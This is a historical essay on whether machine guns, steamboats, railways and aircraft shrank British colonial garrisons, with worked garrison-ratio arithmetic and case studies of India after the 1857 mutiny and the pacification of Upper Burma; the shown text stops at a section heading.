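# Firepower and the Size of Colonial Garrisons

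## How to measure a colonial garrison, and which weapons were said to shrink it

A colonial garrison is the force of soldiers and armed police that a ruling power keeps in a territory after taking it. Between about 1850 and 1940 the European empires in Asia and Africa held very large populations with small garrisons. *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to Headrick's *Power over Peoples* (2010), cites an estimate that Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 percent in 1914. Most people on that land had never agreed to European rule, and some had fought it.

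Civil government was thinly staffed as well. Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'*, counts barely 3,000 European administrators in the British, French and Belgian colonies of Africa in the late 1930s, for an African population of nearly 90 million, or about one official for every 30,000 people. The small number of administrators raises the same question as the small number of soldiers, which is how so few Europeans could collect taxes and enforce orders among so many people.

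One explanation for small colonial garrisons is that machine guns, gunboats and later aircraft created a firepower asymmetry, a large gap in killing power that arises when one side has weapons the other lacks. Another explanation is that local intermediaries did much of the work of holding a colony. These were the chiefs, landlords, clerks, police and soldiers from the subject population through whom the colonial power ruled. Both explanations can be true of the same colony. Finding out how much each contributed requires counting soldiers, and the count depends heavily on who is included.

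### Counting the garrison

The garrison ratio is the number of soldiers and armed police per thousand inhabitants of the territory. An invented colony with 10 million subjects and 6,000 troops, for example, has a ratio of 0.6 per thousand. If the army raised 4,500 of those troops in the colony itself, only 1,500 are metropolitan troops, meaning soldiers sent from the ruling country, and the metropolitan ratio is 0.15 per thousand. Presenting the metropolitan figure as the whole garrison makes the garrison look a quarter of its actual size.

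The two figures also respond differently to change. Suppose the government sends 1,000 of its 1,500 metropolitan soldiers home. If machine guns have made them unnecessary and nobody replaces them, the total ratio falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If the government replaces them with 1,000 local men, the total ratio stays at 0.6. The metropolitan ratio falls to 0.05 in both cases, so it cannot show on its own whether weapons replaced soldiers or local soldiers replaced British ones. Even a fall in the total ratio is weak evidence that weapons replaced soldiers, because the government could also withdraw troops if the population became quieter.

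Locally recruited troops are soldiers whom the ruling power raised in the colony or in another colony and who served under its officers. Which colony they came from matters. Indian soldiers in Iraq after the First World War saved British manpower, but they were foreigners to Iraqis, so their presence was no sign that Iraqis were cooperating. Who paid for the troops is a separate question. Marx, in his 1853 newspaper article *The Future Results of British Rule in India*, observed that England held India by means of "an Indian army maintained at the cost of India". This was some three decades before the Maxim gun, so a ruling country could already hold a colony with few of its own men and little of its own money, without the weapons later credited with making that possible.

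Armed police belong in the count because they do much of the same work as soldiers. Leaving them out can produce a large undercount, as a late British example shows. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) puts the British forces in Malaya in 1952, during a communist insurgency, at close to 40,000 regular troops, 29,800 regular police and 41,300 special constables, for a population of 5.5 million. That is about 7 soldiers per thousand people, or about 20 soldiers and police per thousand, not counting a part-time Home Guard of 210,000.

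Reserves are harder to count. If the invented colony can call on 10,000 soldiers from a neighbouring territory, its ratio in a crisis rises from 0.6 to 1.6 per thousand, and rebels who know this may never test the smaller force. Yet the same 10,000 may also be the reserve of five other colonies, so adding them to every colony's garrison would count them six times. It is sensible to give the resident force first, then the reserve and how long it takes to arrive. Keeping up a garrison also takes more troops than are present at any one time, because units need to recover and retrain between tours. Quinlivan estimates that a force of ten per thousand in a country of only one million people could require the US Army of 1995 to deploy about a quarter of its regular infantry battalions. With rotation, every infantry soldier in the army would have served a tour within two years, and many would have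 started a second. Colonial regiments stayed abroad much longer than the modern six months, which slowed the rotation but did not end it.

Quinlivan measures a garrison against the population rather than the number of rebels because keeping order means protecting and controlling the inhabitants, and that work grows with their number. He quotes Richard Clutterbuck, who wrote about Malaya in 1966 and called the idea that each guerrilla ties down a fixed number of soldiers a dangerous illusion. But colonial population figures were often estimates, and a ratio per head ignores distance. A garrison of 0.6 per thousand inhabitants in a compact river delta is very different from a garrison with the same ratio across a desert.

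When Quinlivan wrote, the United States had about 2.3 sworn police officers per thousand people, for a population that mostly accepted its laws. The American constabulary in occupied Germany had 2.2 per thousand. Northern Ireland, like Malaya, had about 20. U.S. Army guidance on counterinsurgency, which counts both local and foreign soldiers and police, reports that most recommendations lie between 20 and 25 per thousand. At 20 per thousand, the invented colony would need 200,000 men rather than 6,000.

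That comparison needs care. Quinlivan offers his cases as illustrations, not proof, and they include forces that achieved rather little. The United Nations mission in Cambodia, at 2.2 per thousand, had no presence outside the large towns. The foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density*, a historical study of the subject, notes that the figure of 20 rests on some questionable assumptions. The larger figures also come from places in the middle of an insurgency, while a colonial garrison in a quiet year was doing a different job. A garrison ratio therefore needs a date, so that readers can compare one revolt with another.

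### Taking a country and keeping it

Conquest means defeating organised armies, and holding means collecting taxes and enforcing orders over the long term afterwards. Colonial governments called the period between the two pacification, meaning the suppression of armed resistance after the formal conquest, and in some places it took longer than the war.

*War, Trade and Natural Resources* (Findlay and O'Rourke 2010) presents a small model of empire in which a people of *N* persons puts *A* of them in the army and leaves *L* = *N* − *A* to work the land. The army holds a circle of radius *r*(*A*). Each added soldier extends the radius by less than the one before, because supply lines lengthen. Territory is *T* = π*r*(*A*)², and output, which depends on land and labour, is *Q* = *F*(*T*, *L*). The army is the best size when one more soldier would add as much output by winning land as he would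 by farming. A better weapon raises *r* for every value of *A*. The same territory then needs fewer soldiers, though a ruler may prefer to keep the soldiers and take more territory.

Findlay and O'Rourke treat *A* as a standing force, because an empire must keep protecting land after taking it. But the enemies in their model live outside the circle of land the empire holds. In the basic version, the conquerors kill or expel the inhabitants. In an extended version, the inhabitants become citizens who work and serve in the army. A British colony of the period fits neither version, because the inhabitants stayed without equal rights and the garrison did much of its work among them. So the model is a good account of how firepower extends an army's reach, but a poor account of the force needed to make a colony's inhabitants obey.

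For that second cost, Findlay and O'Rourke borrow Owen Lattimore's distinction between a society's military range, the area over which its forces can strike effectively, and its administrative range, the area it can govern directly from the centre. Lattimore suggested that feudalism arises where the military range exceeds the administrative range. The centre leaves local government to a vassal and uses force, if necessary, to collect what the vassal owes. On this reasoning, a weapon that doubles the military range but leaves the administrative range unchanged enlarges the area that somebody else must govern, without bringing more people under direct government. Richens describes something close to this in Africa, where the few administrators had to work through chiefs and customary law. This is called indirect rule, government through existing local rulers who keep courts and tax powers under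 colonial supervision. The cases address why better weapons did not remove the need for such rulers.

### What each tool did

The river steamboat was an early example of a weapon said to shrink garrisons. A shallow steamboat could carry guns and stores upriver against the current, which sailing ships struggled to do. *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of a 1979 article by Headrick, credits river steamboats with a major part in the British victory over China in the Opium War of the 1840s. It adds that they allowed a relatively small force to control large areas of a country where life centred on the rivers. The advantage was limited to land near rivers, about as far inland as the boats' guns could reach.

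In some early nineteenth-century expeditions into the African interior, tropical disease killed more than half of the Europeans. Quinine suppresses the malaria parasite in the blood, and Europeans who took it regularly as a preventive were much more likely to survive. Quinine reduced the number of replacements a European unit needed, but it also weakened one of the reasons for recruiting Africans, so by itself it made a larger metropolitan garrison more practical.

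Until the 1830s the British infantry used a musket much like the one carried at Blenheim in 1704. Soldiers loaded it from the muzzle, usually standing up. Percussion caps made firing more reliable, and rifling, the spiral grooves that spin a bullet, made it more accurate. Breech-loading rifles then let soldiers load from the rear, which was faster and could be done lying down. The Maxim gun of the 1880s used the recoil of each shot to eject the empty case and load the next round, so a few men could keep up the fire of a much larger body of riflemen.

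These weapons were most effective against an enemy in the open. *Imperialism and War Technology* attributes much of the defeat of African and Asian armies to their habit of attacking, when the new guns favoured the defence. Some early guerrillas, and groups that obtained European weapons for a time, were remarkably hard to suppress. This matters for garrisons because a machine gun is useful mainly as a threat against a village that hides its grain from the tax collector rather than attacking.

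The case that the telegraph and the railway made garrisons smaller is more direct. Marx quotes Colonel Warren, Town Major of Fort St William in Calcutta, who told a House of Commons committee what railways would do for the army in India. News that took days or weeks to arrive would take hours. Orders, troops and stores would follow more quickly, soldiers could live at healthier stations farther away, and fewer stores would rot in depots. Warren concluded that the number of troops "might be diminished in direct proportion to their effectiveness". He was making a forecast at a time when India had hardly any railways.

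Mobility makes a small garrison possible if revolts break out in only a few places at a time. Suppose the invented colony has ten districts of a million people each, and that 200 soldiers are enough for a quiet district and 1,200 for one in revolt. If soldiers cannot reach another district in time, each district needs its own 1,200, which makes 12,000 men, or 1.2 per thousand people. If a railway can carry them, the colony needs 200 in each district plus a reserve of 1,000 for every revolt it expects at one time. A garrison of 6,000 can then handle four revolts at once but not five, and it may not be able to handle even one if the rebels tear up the track.

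Aircraft were the last of these weapons to arrive. According to Headrick, they came as the older advantage was wearing off, because non-Western peoples had begun to acquire modern weapons and learn the tactics for using them. Aircraft promised to restore that advantage. They could reach mountains, marshes and deserts that an infantry column would take weeks to reach, if it got there at all. Britain based its policy of air control on this, making aircraft under an air force commander the main means of keeping order in a territory. The policy was supposed to reduce the number of battalions needed, so from the start it was a claim about holding territory.

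### Headrick's thesis and his second thoughts

Headrick is the historian most closely associated with the argument that technology explains the speed of European expansion. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), he complained that other historians had studied the imperialists' motives at length but taken their means for granted. He argued that steam engines, better firearms and medical advances enabled Europeans to do in Africa and Asia what they had long had reasons to do. In his later introduction, he credits the revolution in firearms with making expansion "cheap, easy, and rapid", but he calls technology a necessary, if not sufficient, explanation. Textbooks can be less careful. The college chapter *3.20 Technology* states simply that technology explains the growth of European dominance over the nineteenth century.

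Nearly thirty years later, in *Power over Peoples*, Headrick asked whether his conclusion held for other times and places, and found that it often did not. He added the environment, which could help the invader, as disease did in the Americas, or stop him, as disease did in Africa until the nineteenth century. He also added the response of the society under attack. Some societies submitted, and some copied Western technology, successfully in Japan but unsuccessfully in early nineteenth-century Egypt. Headrick was most interested in those that found ways to resist with simple means. Princeton University Press's page for the book summarizes his argument that technology works only in a specific environment and that the other side may respond in unexpected ways. Headrick himself writes that "power over people is often ephemeral", even where power over nature lasts.

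One of his examples is the British conquest of India, most of which was complete before the new rifles existed. He finds that technology does not adequately explain it, and he credits tactics and organisation instead. The simple form of the thesis therefore fits the largest colony poorly, at least as an account of its conquest.

Accounts of the subject often pass over whether the tools also reduced the number of soldiers needed after a conquest. *Imperialism and War Technology* says the new weapons allowed tiny forces to overwhelm huge armies and to control vast areas, as if the second followed from the first. It might follow if defeat on the battlefield persuaded the rest of the population to pay taxes. But a quick victory might also leave the invader with a large country, no local government and a need for more troops than the war had taken.

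The six cases that follow (India after 1857, Upper Burma, Sudan, Northern Nigeria, Iraq and Palestine) differ in which weapons the government relied on most and in how much local people cooperated with it. All six are British, so habits of rule common to the whole empire could explain some of what looks like an effect of the weapons.

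## India after 1857: railways, artillery and an army that was mostly Indian

India was by far the largest of the six territories, and most of its garrison was Indian long before the machine gun. Until 1858 the East India Company, a trading company that had become a government, kept separate armies in Bengal, Madras and Bombay. The India Office, the British ministry for India, put their combined strength at the end of 1856 at 40,000 European and 215,000 Indian soldiers in its 1889 *Memorandum on Some of the Results of Indian Administration*. Indian princes paid for contingents of another 32,000 men. David (2001), in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*, counts 43,000 Europeans. Sir Charles Wood, the minister for India, told the House of Commons in 1865 that the Indian part had been 265,000 (Hansard). The Indian totals probably differ because some include contingents and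 irregular corps and others do not. On any of these counts there were between five and seven Indian soldiers for each European.

### The mutiny of the Bengal Army

The Bengal Army drew its men from a narrow group. According to an 1856 gazetteer reprinted by The Victorian Web, 83 per cent of its sepoys (Indian infantrymen) were Hindus, mostly of the higher castes. Many came from Oudh and the neighbouring provinces. Men from the same background served across the regiments, so a grievance in one could easily spread to the rest.

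Early in 1857 a rumour spread that the cartridges for a new rifle, which soldiers had to bite open, were greased with cow and pig fat. Cow fat was unacceptable to Hindus and pig fat to Muslims. David thinks the cartridges mattered less than pay, promotion and bad relations with officers. Three regiments at Meerut mutinied on 10 May. Within six weeks, 39 of the 74 regular regiments of Bengal infantry had mutinied or been disbanded, and the British had disarmed another 13 that they no longer trusted.

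By David's estimates for 1857 and 1858, about 55 per cent of the roughly 66,000 men in the regular Bengal infantry mutinied and about 9 per cent stayed loyal. The British disarmed or disbanded nearly all the rest, and so lost their service too. About half of the roughly 1,570 Indian gunners in the Bengal foot artillery mutinied. The British disarmed almost all the others, and David lists 14 as loyal.

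At Cawnpore, on the Ganges, the Company had three regiments of Indian infantry, one of Indian cavalry and two companies of Indian gunners. The European troops there were a company of artillery, 15 invalids and 140 other soldiers. All the Indian units mutinied on 4 and 5 June, though some men stayed loyal, and the mutineers besieged the Europeans for three weeks. Only a handful of the Europeans survived. A British officer who investigated afterwards reported that Azimullah, an adviser to the rebel leader Nana Sahib, had argued that Europeans in India numbered scarcely a quarter of the Indian army and were powerless once that army had mutinied.

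Azimullah's arithmetic, if anything, made the British position look better than it was. The mutineers had the Company's own drill, muskets and artillery, so the British did not have much advantage in firepower. A British spy at Delhi in mid-August counted 17,975 mutineers with 33 guns. Azimullah was wrong about the outcome because most of the Madras and Bombay armies did not join in, and because the British could bring in more Europeans and recruit other Indians. By David's figures, India had 98,000 European officers and men when the fighting ended in 1859, more than twice the number before the mutiny.

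Many of the new Indian soldiers came from the Punjab, which Britain had annexed only in 1849. A report on the province, printed in June 1859 in the London Gazette, the government's official journal, lists the Punjab force as 24,815 men of the old establishment, including organised police, and 34,000 new ones. The Chief Commissioner, John Lawrence, did not want Punjabis to notice that "the physical force in the country was on their side". He took some comfort from their divisions, since the troops belonged to many tribes and religions, and some of the Muslims had already fought against the Sikhs.

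Lawrence had good reason to worry, because there were too few Europeans nearby to stop the Punjab troops if they had acted together. British control therefore depended partly on those troops not knowing their own strength. The same report explains why Lawrence, who had ordered mutineers killed by every available means, later favoured an amnesty for lesser offenders. The government could not spare the European troops for a guerrilla war over a wide area with no end in sight. British troops had retaken the cities by then, but controlling the countryside by force alone would have required more British troops than there were.

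### The Peel Commission's remedies

The British government took over India from the East India Company in August 1858. A Royal Commission under Major-General Jonathan Peel, the war minister, heard 47 witnesses on the future of the Indian army and reported in March 1859. It recommended about 80,000 European troops, with 50,000 in Bengal and 15,000 each in Madras and Bombay. It also recommended that Indians in the cavalry and infantry outnumber Europeans by no more than two to one in Bengal and three to one in the other two armies.

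Charles Buxton, a member of the House of Commons, said in 1859 that this meant 190,000 sepoys, according to Hansard. That is twice 50,000 plus three times 30,000. But the commission had set the ratios as upper limits, so 190,000 was the most it would allow. Buxton pointed out that the total left out 97,000 military police, who by the commission's account hardly differed from regular sepoys. With them the garrison would come to 367,000 men.

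He thought the plan was circular, because the government proposed to arm nearly 300,000 Indians and then send 80,000 Europeans to watch them. Nobody expected an invasion, and the government had little to fear from unarmed civilians. The danger came from the troops it had trained and armed. He said Europeans could put down a mutiny but not prevent one, since sepoys had mutinied in 1857 even where defeat was certain. He had searched the evidence for any reasoning behind the numbers and found none. Of the 27 witnesses who gave a figure for Bengal, 18 had wanted fewer than 50,000 Europeans.

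Lord Stanley, who had sat on the commission, answered that no one could prove whether the right number of Europeans was 60,000 or 80,000. He accepted that the army should shrink once railways connected the main stations, the newer provinces had settled down and more of the population had been disarmed. He also said that one European soldier cost as much as eight Indians. At that rate, 80,000 Europeans would cost as much as 640,000 sepoys. The Europeans were there to protect the government against its own Indian troops, and they would take more than three-quarters of the money despite being the smaller part of the proposed army.

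Britain also had trouble finding the men. In another debate that year, recorded in Hansard, Henry Baillie told the Commons that the army was already 10,000 men below the number Parliament had voted, even after lowering the height standard for recruits. The government had called out 23,000 militia in peacetime to fill the gaps. Baillie doubted that Britain could keep 80,000 men in India during a European war.

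The commission's cheapest remedy was to have Europeans man the artillery almost everywhere, except where the climate was especially hard on them. By 1865, according to Wood, India had between 12,000 and 13,000 European artillerymen. The Indian gunners, about 2,000 of them, were scattered in small parties with two or three guns each. In 1889 Europeans manned 88 of the 103 batteries. The British also tried to station one European regiment with every two Indian ones, so that no major post was without Europeans. An Indian regiment that mutinied would still have its rifles, but it would probably face artillery with none of its own. In 1865, then, no more than about 13,000 European gunners gave the British a firepower advantage over the Indian troops in their own garrison.

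Some politicians wanted to extend the same idea to the police. In 1859 William Vansittart proposed that policemen who needed firearms should carry the old percussion musket, not the new rifle. In 1865 Wood told the Commons that he had ordered the muskets some policemen still carried to be withdrawn.

### Recruiting regiments that would not join each other

The commission also recommended that the army recruit from different peoples and castes and mix them within each regiment. Wood preferred to keep the regiments different from one another. He wrote in 1861 that if one regiment mutinied, he wanted the next to be "so alien that it would be ready to fire into it".

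Recruiting separately from several communities makes small mutinies more likely but a general mutiny much less likely. Suppose an army draws equally on four communities, each with a 10 per cent chance of mutinying in a given crisis. If they all share the same grievances and follow one another, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing the whole army. If each decides independently, that chance falls to 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one mutinies rises to 34 per cent, but three-quarters of the army is then usually still available to deal with it. This calculation overstates the benefit, because a cut in pay or an insult to religion may anger several communities at once.

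In 1862 the government settled on a compromise for the Bengal infantry. Some regiments recruited from a single community and others from a particular district. Sixteen had companies that each came from a different community, and fifteen mixed everyone together. Over the next twenty years, more and more commanders of the fully mixed regiments reported that their men were losing their sense of difference and becoming loyal to the regiment. The government saw this as a step towards a joint mutiny and abolished the mixed system in 1883.

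Recruitment also moved away from Oudh towards Nepal, the Punjab and the North-West Frontier. By 1893 only nine of the 64 Bengal infantry regiments consisted of high-caste men. Many of the new recruits were outsiders in the districts they might have to control, as a Gurkha from Nepal would be in Bihar.

The Indian army had 20 mutinies between 1858 and 1947, none before 1886 and half during the two world wars. Most were peaceful protests about pay, promotion or conditions, and none of the fifteen between the 1880s and the 1930s involved more than one regiment. David credits the European troops, their control of the artillery and the change in recruitment. He also credits better treatment, as Indian officers gained responsibility and pay, and promotion depended less on age. These reforms happened together, so the absence of a second general mutiny cannot show which mattered most. Higher pay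 does little to explain why ordinary infantrymen did not rebel, since they earned seven rupees a month both before the mutiny and in 1894, although food had become much more expensive. By the late 1870s most regiments were short of men, and discontented villagers seem to have avoided enlisting rather than joining the army and mutinying.

### Railways and the single reserve

Lord Dalhousie, the Governor-General, made the military case for Indian railways in 1853. *Railway Policing and Security in Colonial India, c. 1860–1930* (Srinivasan, Tiwari and Silas, 2006) reports that he told the Company's directors that troops would reach some regions in days instead of months. The telegraph would bring news of trouble within hours. One reserve could then back up many posts, and each post could be smaller.

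India had 300 miles of railway in 1857 and 14,000 in 1887. The India Office calculated that troops now moved 400 miles a day instead of 10, at a sixth of the old cost. A riot could have become a rebellion in the forty days that soldiers had once needed to travel 400 miles. The army could also quarter many more of its European soldiers in the hills, where fewer fell ill, and still have them within reach of the plains.

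The province of Bengal had 70 million people in 1889 and fewer than 7,500 soldiers, nearly half of them for the defence of Calcutta. That is about 0.11 soldiers per thousand people, or one for every 9,000. So few would probably not have been enough without reinforcements that could arrive quickly. The railway explains how the government could risk such a small garrison, but not why Bengal was so quiet. Bengal was also one of the oldest British provinces, with settled landlords and courts, and the figure excludes its police.

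The government also had to protect the railways. Srinivasan and colleagues think officials must soon have realized that their greatest asset might become a weak point. Rebels who could not defeat a regiment might still delay it by removing a rail. Robbers also used the trains to travel long distances to and from their crimes. The government therefore spent part of what it saved on garrisons to police the line. Relying on railways to keep garrisons small worked best when the people living beside the track did not interfere with it.

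### Did the garrison shrink?

The India Office supplied the counts for 1856 and 1889 in the table below, and the other two come from statements in the Commons.

| Year | European soldiers | Indian soldiers | Total | Indians per European |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1856 | 40,000 | 215,000 | 255,000 | 5.4 |
| 1859 | 111,000 | 270,000 | 381,000 | 2.4 |
| 1865 | 68,000 | 114,000 | 182,000 | 1.7 |
| 1889 | 72,000 | 152,000 | 224,000 | 2.1 |

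Between 1856 and 1889 the total number of troops in India fell by 12 per cent, while the number of Europeans rose by 80 per cent. If the 1856 total includes the princes' contingents, the fall is 22 per cent. It probably should include them, because the 1889 total includes the regular contingents. The figures usually given for the late 1890s, about 74,000 Europeans and 140,000 Indians, continue this pattern.

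The India Office put the population at 270 million in 1889, which gives a garrison ratio of 0.83 per thousand and a metropolitan ratio of 0.27. For the late 1890s, with about 290 million people, the ratios were roughly 0.74 and 0.26. No one can calculate the ratios for 1856 with any confidence, because the first census of all India took place in 1871. Officials had previously estimated the population of Bengal at 38 to 42 million, but the census found 67 million. If India had between 200 and 250 million people in 1856, the garrison ratio was between 1.0 and 1.3 per thousand and the metropolitan ratio between 0.16 and 0.20. On those assumptions, the garrison ratio had fallen by roughly a fifth to a third by 1889, while the metropolitan ratio had risen by at least a third.

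Almost all of the reduction in the garrison had happened by 1865, when the railway network was still small, which makes technology an unlikely cause. The reduction came from distrust of Indian soldiers and a shortage of money. Over the next 24 years the army replaced its muskets with breech-loading rifles and the railways spread across the country, but the garrison grew by about 42,000 men. Colonel Warren's forecast that troop numbers could fall in direct proportion to increases in their effectiveness did not come true. The India Office thought railways had made it ten times easier to concentrate troops, but the army was still far larger than a tenth of its former size.

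The best reply to this is that the army had other work. The India Office insisted that the need for troops inside India had fallen, but that recent events had forced the government to strengthen the army. Russian posts had moved some 570 miles closer to the Indian frontier since 1857, and Britain had fought a war in Afghanistan and just annexed Upper Burma. Indian regiments would later serve as a reserve for the empire, including in Mesopotamia. Railways may well have freed soldiers from garrison duty for use elsewhere. The small force in Bengal supports this, but the army's total size cannot confirm it, since the same regiment could guard the frontier one year and a city the next.

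Police complicate the comparison further, because some of the apparent reduction in the army came from transferring guard duties to them. In 1865 Vansittart gave a total of 274,713 for Indian troops, police and other organised levies. Subtracting Wood's figure of 114,000 soldiers leaves about 160,000 men. Many of these were not armed police, and Wood said that only about 40,000 had ever carried arms like soldiers.

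The smaller army also cost more. Spending rose 60 per cent, from 12.75 million tens of rupees in 1856 to 20.46 million in 1887–88, though the later sum includes some temporary costs in Burma and losses from the falling value of silver. European soldiers cost more than Indian soldiers, and the new rifles, guns and barracks cost more than the old ones.

Better health helped Britain enlarge its European force in India instead of reducing it. Before the mutiny, 69 of every thousand European soldiers there died in an average year. In the four years to 1886 the figure was 13. In a force of 80,000, those rates would mean about 5,500 and about 1,000 deaths a year. The India Office credited barracks, hill stations and sanitation for the improvement.

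The balance between British and Indian troops changed little in the decades that followed. In 1930, when the garrison also had aircraft and tanks, the minister for India gave the proportion as 1 to 2.4 (Hansard, 1930). He warned against comparing this with the ratios of 1859, which covered only cavalry and infantry. But the government evidently had not used the new weapons to return to an army with five Indians for each European.

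### Judges, clerks and village records

Soldiers did little of the daily work of holding India. In January 1888 the senior civil service had 964 members, of whom 59 were Indian. About 60 million of India's 270 million people lived in states that princes governed under British control, so the territory under direct British rule had one senior official for every 218,000 people. By Richens's figure, colonial Africa in the 1930s had far more administrators for its population, with one European administrator for about 30,000 people, although the two counts do not cover quite the same ranks.

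There were 2,588 subordinate judges and magistrates below the senior service, and 2,553 of them were Indian, including 104 people of mixed descent whom the India Office counted as Indian. Indian judges heard nine-tenths of new civil suits. More than 2,000 unpaid Indian magistrates dealt with minor offences, and village watchmen still answered to village elders. These local intermediaries made British orders effective in places most soldiers never visited.

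Tax collection is a good test of a government's hold on its territory. In one year in the late 1880s the government of Bombay collected land revenue from 1,409,880 payers and began recovery proceedings only 4,096 times, or about three for every thousand payers. Its garrison was too small to have collected the money by force. The low figure does not prove that people were content, since a farmer might pay because he feared losing his land or thought resistance was hopeless. The India Office was also reviewing its own record for Parliament, so its claims about satisfied subjects deserve less trust than its counts of judges and troops.

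Britain also relied on the Indian princes. Almost all the great ones had stayed loyal during the mutiny, and afterwards the government promised to recognise their adopted heirs, so they no longer feared that Britain would annex a state when its ruler died without a son. The promise required very little of Britain, and it gave men with their own revenues and soldiers a reason to keep the British in power.

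The India Office wrote that full and correct information was the basis of good government, "more especially in a country subject to foreign rule". By 1889 it had censuses, field-by-field land surveys and weekly crop reports. Much of this came from records that villages kept themselves, so the government relied on Indians for its knowledge of India as well as its soldiers. In 1859 Wood told the Commons that the army would have to grow indefinitely if the government ignored the feelings of the people, which is close to the philosopher Hume's view that governments rest on opinion.

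### The strain of 1942 and 1946

In August 1942, with a Japanese army on the border, the Indian National Congress demanded that Britain leave India. The government arrested the party's leaders, and crowds in Bihar and the eastern United Provinces attacked police stations, cut telegraph wires and tore up railway track. For a time they isolated whole districts from the reserves that the railways were supposed to bring. The Viceroy told Churchill it was the most serious rebellion since 1857. Historians usually say the government used 57 battalions to suppress it, perhaps 45,000 men if each had about 800. It could spare that many because India was full of troops for the war with Japan, and a peacetime garrison would have found this much harder. The Indian army, by then far larger than in peacetime, obeyed its orders, and the government regained control of most places within weeks.

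In February 1946 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy in Bombay went on strike over food, pay and insults from officers. The protest spread to about 20,000 men in some 78 ships and 20 shore stations, and the strikers controlled warships with working guns. British commanders could still have destroyed the ships with their soldiers and aircraft. In the streets of Bombay, troops and police killed more than 200 people. The mutiny ended after less than a week, when Vallabhbhai Patel of the Congress and leaders of the Muslim League urged the sailors to surrender.

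## Upper Burma, 1885 to 1890: a quick conquest that needed more troops afterwards

Upper Burma was the inland kingdom that stayed independent after Britain annexed the coast and the Irrawaddy delta in 1852. Unlike India in 1857, it had no British-trained army that could mutiny. Britain conquered it in about two weeks in November 1885 with some 9,000 fighting men. Fifteen months later Britain had nearly 28,000 soldiers in the country, and the last large resistance bands held out until 1890.

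Charles Crosthwaite ran the British administration of Burma as Chief Commissioner from 1887 to 1890. In *The Pacification of Burma* (1912), he says that the invasion took hardly a month and the pacification four years. He was defending his own record, so his account is most trustworthy where it reflects badly on him.

### Up the river by steamer

The war began with a dispute over teak, in which the Burmese government fined a British company for breaking its logging contract and refused to go to arbitration. According to FIBIS's *3rd Burma War*, a page from a family-history society for British India, the British ultimatum that followed would have made Burma a vassal state. King Thibaw did not accept it, and Major-General Harry Prendergast took an army up the Irrawaddy. According to FIBIS, the army had 9,034 fighting men, 2,810 Indian followers and 67 guns, plus 24 machine guns for use on the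 river.

The main fort on the way was Minhla, which the Burmese had built with help from European engineers. On 17 November the boats bombarded it while Indian infantry landed and attacked from the shore. The Burmese lost about 170 killed and 276 prisoners, and British losses were small. Over the next few days the naval guns silenced the batteries farther up. River forts suited the attackers because the defenders were in a known place within range of guns on the river, but capturing Minhla still took infantry.

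Speed probably mattered as much as the guns. Crosthwaite thinks Thibaw may have meant to train his army for six months before fighting, but the steamers were outside Ava, a few miles from the capital, within two weeks. His envoys offered to surrender on 26 November. By the 29th the British held Mandalay and Thibaw was on his way into exile.

Most of the Burmese army was at Ava, and it refused the order to surrender. Before Prendergast could land his men, the Burmese soldiers scattered across the country with their weapons. The British had come by boat, without cavalry or pack animals, so they could not chase them. The British had reached the capital so quickly that they never had to defeat the main army, and many of its men became guerrillas.

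### Governing without the court

At first the British kept the Hlutdaw, the king's council of ministers, under the guidance of a British officer, and told the king's officials to carry on. Within weeks they had removed Mandalay and three other districts from the council's control. They annexed the country on 1 January 1886, made it a province of British India on 26 February and then dissolved the council. Crosthwaite thinks the confusion discouraged people who were ready to submit. He admits that Britain had destroyed the old government "before we had decided what we should do with it".

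Lord Dufferin, the Viceroy of India, wanted the simplest and cheapest administration possible. He planned for one British civil officer and one British police officer in each district, working through the existing town governors and village headmen. There were soon 17 districts, covering nearly 100,000 square miles with no roads in the interior. The plan depended on these local officials, but the British had removed the court that appointed the senior ones and could not protect the rest. The India Office later noted that it had needed Europeans in Upper Burma for some junior posts that normally went to Indians in other provinces.

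The district around Minhla shows how this plan failed. By mid-December 1885 Robert Phayre, the officer in charge, had persuaded all the Burmese officials on the right bank of the river to serve the new government, and taxes were coming in. Two local leaders held out: Bo Swe, the hereditary headman of a village near the old frontier, and Ottama, a former monk. Malaria forced the British to withdraw troops from the foot of the hills, and Bo Swe's men moved back in. They killed Phayre in June 1886 when he attacked them with about a hundred Indian soldiers and police. By the end of August the insurgents held the whole western part of the district.

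The British called the insurgents dacoits, an Indian word for gang robbers. The bands collected taxes from the villages and punished anyone who helped the British. General Sir George White, who commanded the field force, reported in July 1886 that they saved their worst cruelty for people who had taken office under the new government. His columns usually arrived too late, and the villagers then made terms with the bands and misled the troops looking for them.

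Superior weapons helped little when the enemy would not stand and fight. In October 1887 two British officers and a small party surprised a village called Chaungwa before dawn, then rode away through thick jungle. For more than an hour, unseen men repeatedly fired a volley from about 50 yards, moved ahead and waited for the party again. The party lost one man and had to abandon its ponies. Disease was a greater danger than ambush. From the invasion to July 1886, disease killed 270 officers and men, while 62 died in action or of wounds. The army sent another 959 away as invalids.

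### A garrison three times the size of the invading force

The troop numbers for 1887 come from Hansard's record of what Sir John Gorst, a minister at the India Office, told Parliament. The table also gives the size of the invasion force and Crosthwaite's figures for 1886 and for the military police, who were organised and armed like soldiers. The ratios assume a population of 3 million, roughly the 1891 census count excluding the Shan States, the principalities in the eastern hills.

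| Date | Troops | Military police | Soldiers and police per thousand people |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1885 | 9,034 | none | 3.0 |
| Mid-1886 | about 14,000 | up to 3,300 | 5 to 6 |
| February 1887 | 27,859 | 5,000 to 6,000 | about 11 |
| End of 1887 | 18,066 | up to 17,880 | 11 to 12 |

The army shrank by almost 10,000 men during 1887, but the total garrison did not, because the police had grown by about as much. The last ratio is a range because some of the police may have been in Lower Burma. *November 1885*, a page on the Burmese history website Lost Footsteps, says that the pacification required 40,000 men, which is plausible if the figure includes the police and some of the garrison of Lower Burma.

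The garrison numbered 11 to 12 per thousand inhabitants, about fourteen times India's ratio in 1889 but well below Malaya's 20 per thousand in 1952. British soldiers alone numbered 2.3 per thousand in February 1887 and 1.3 at the end of the year.

The army began to cut its force further in the spring of 1888. In about 1900, the whole of Burma had roughly 10,000 soldiers and 15,000 military police for 10.5 million people, or between two and three per thousand. The ratio in Upper Burma was probably higher. So a decade after the fighting, Burma still needed a denser garrison than India, even though it had steamers and a railway to Mandalay.

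Extra army spending in Upper Burma came to 31 million rupees by March 1888, including an estimate for the final year. About four-fifths of it was spent after March 1886, by which time the king had been gone for four months. The new province's revenue did not even cover its public works.

### Posts, patrols and Indian police

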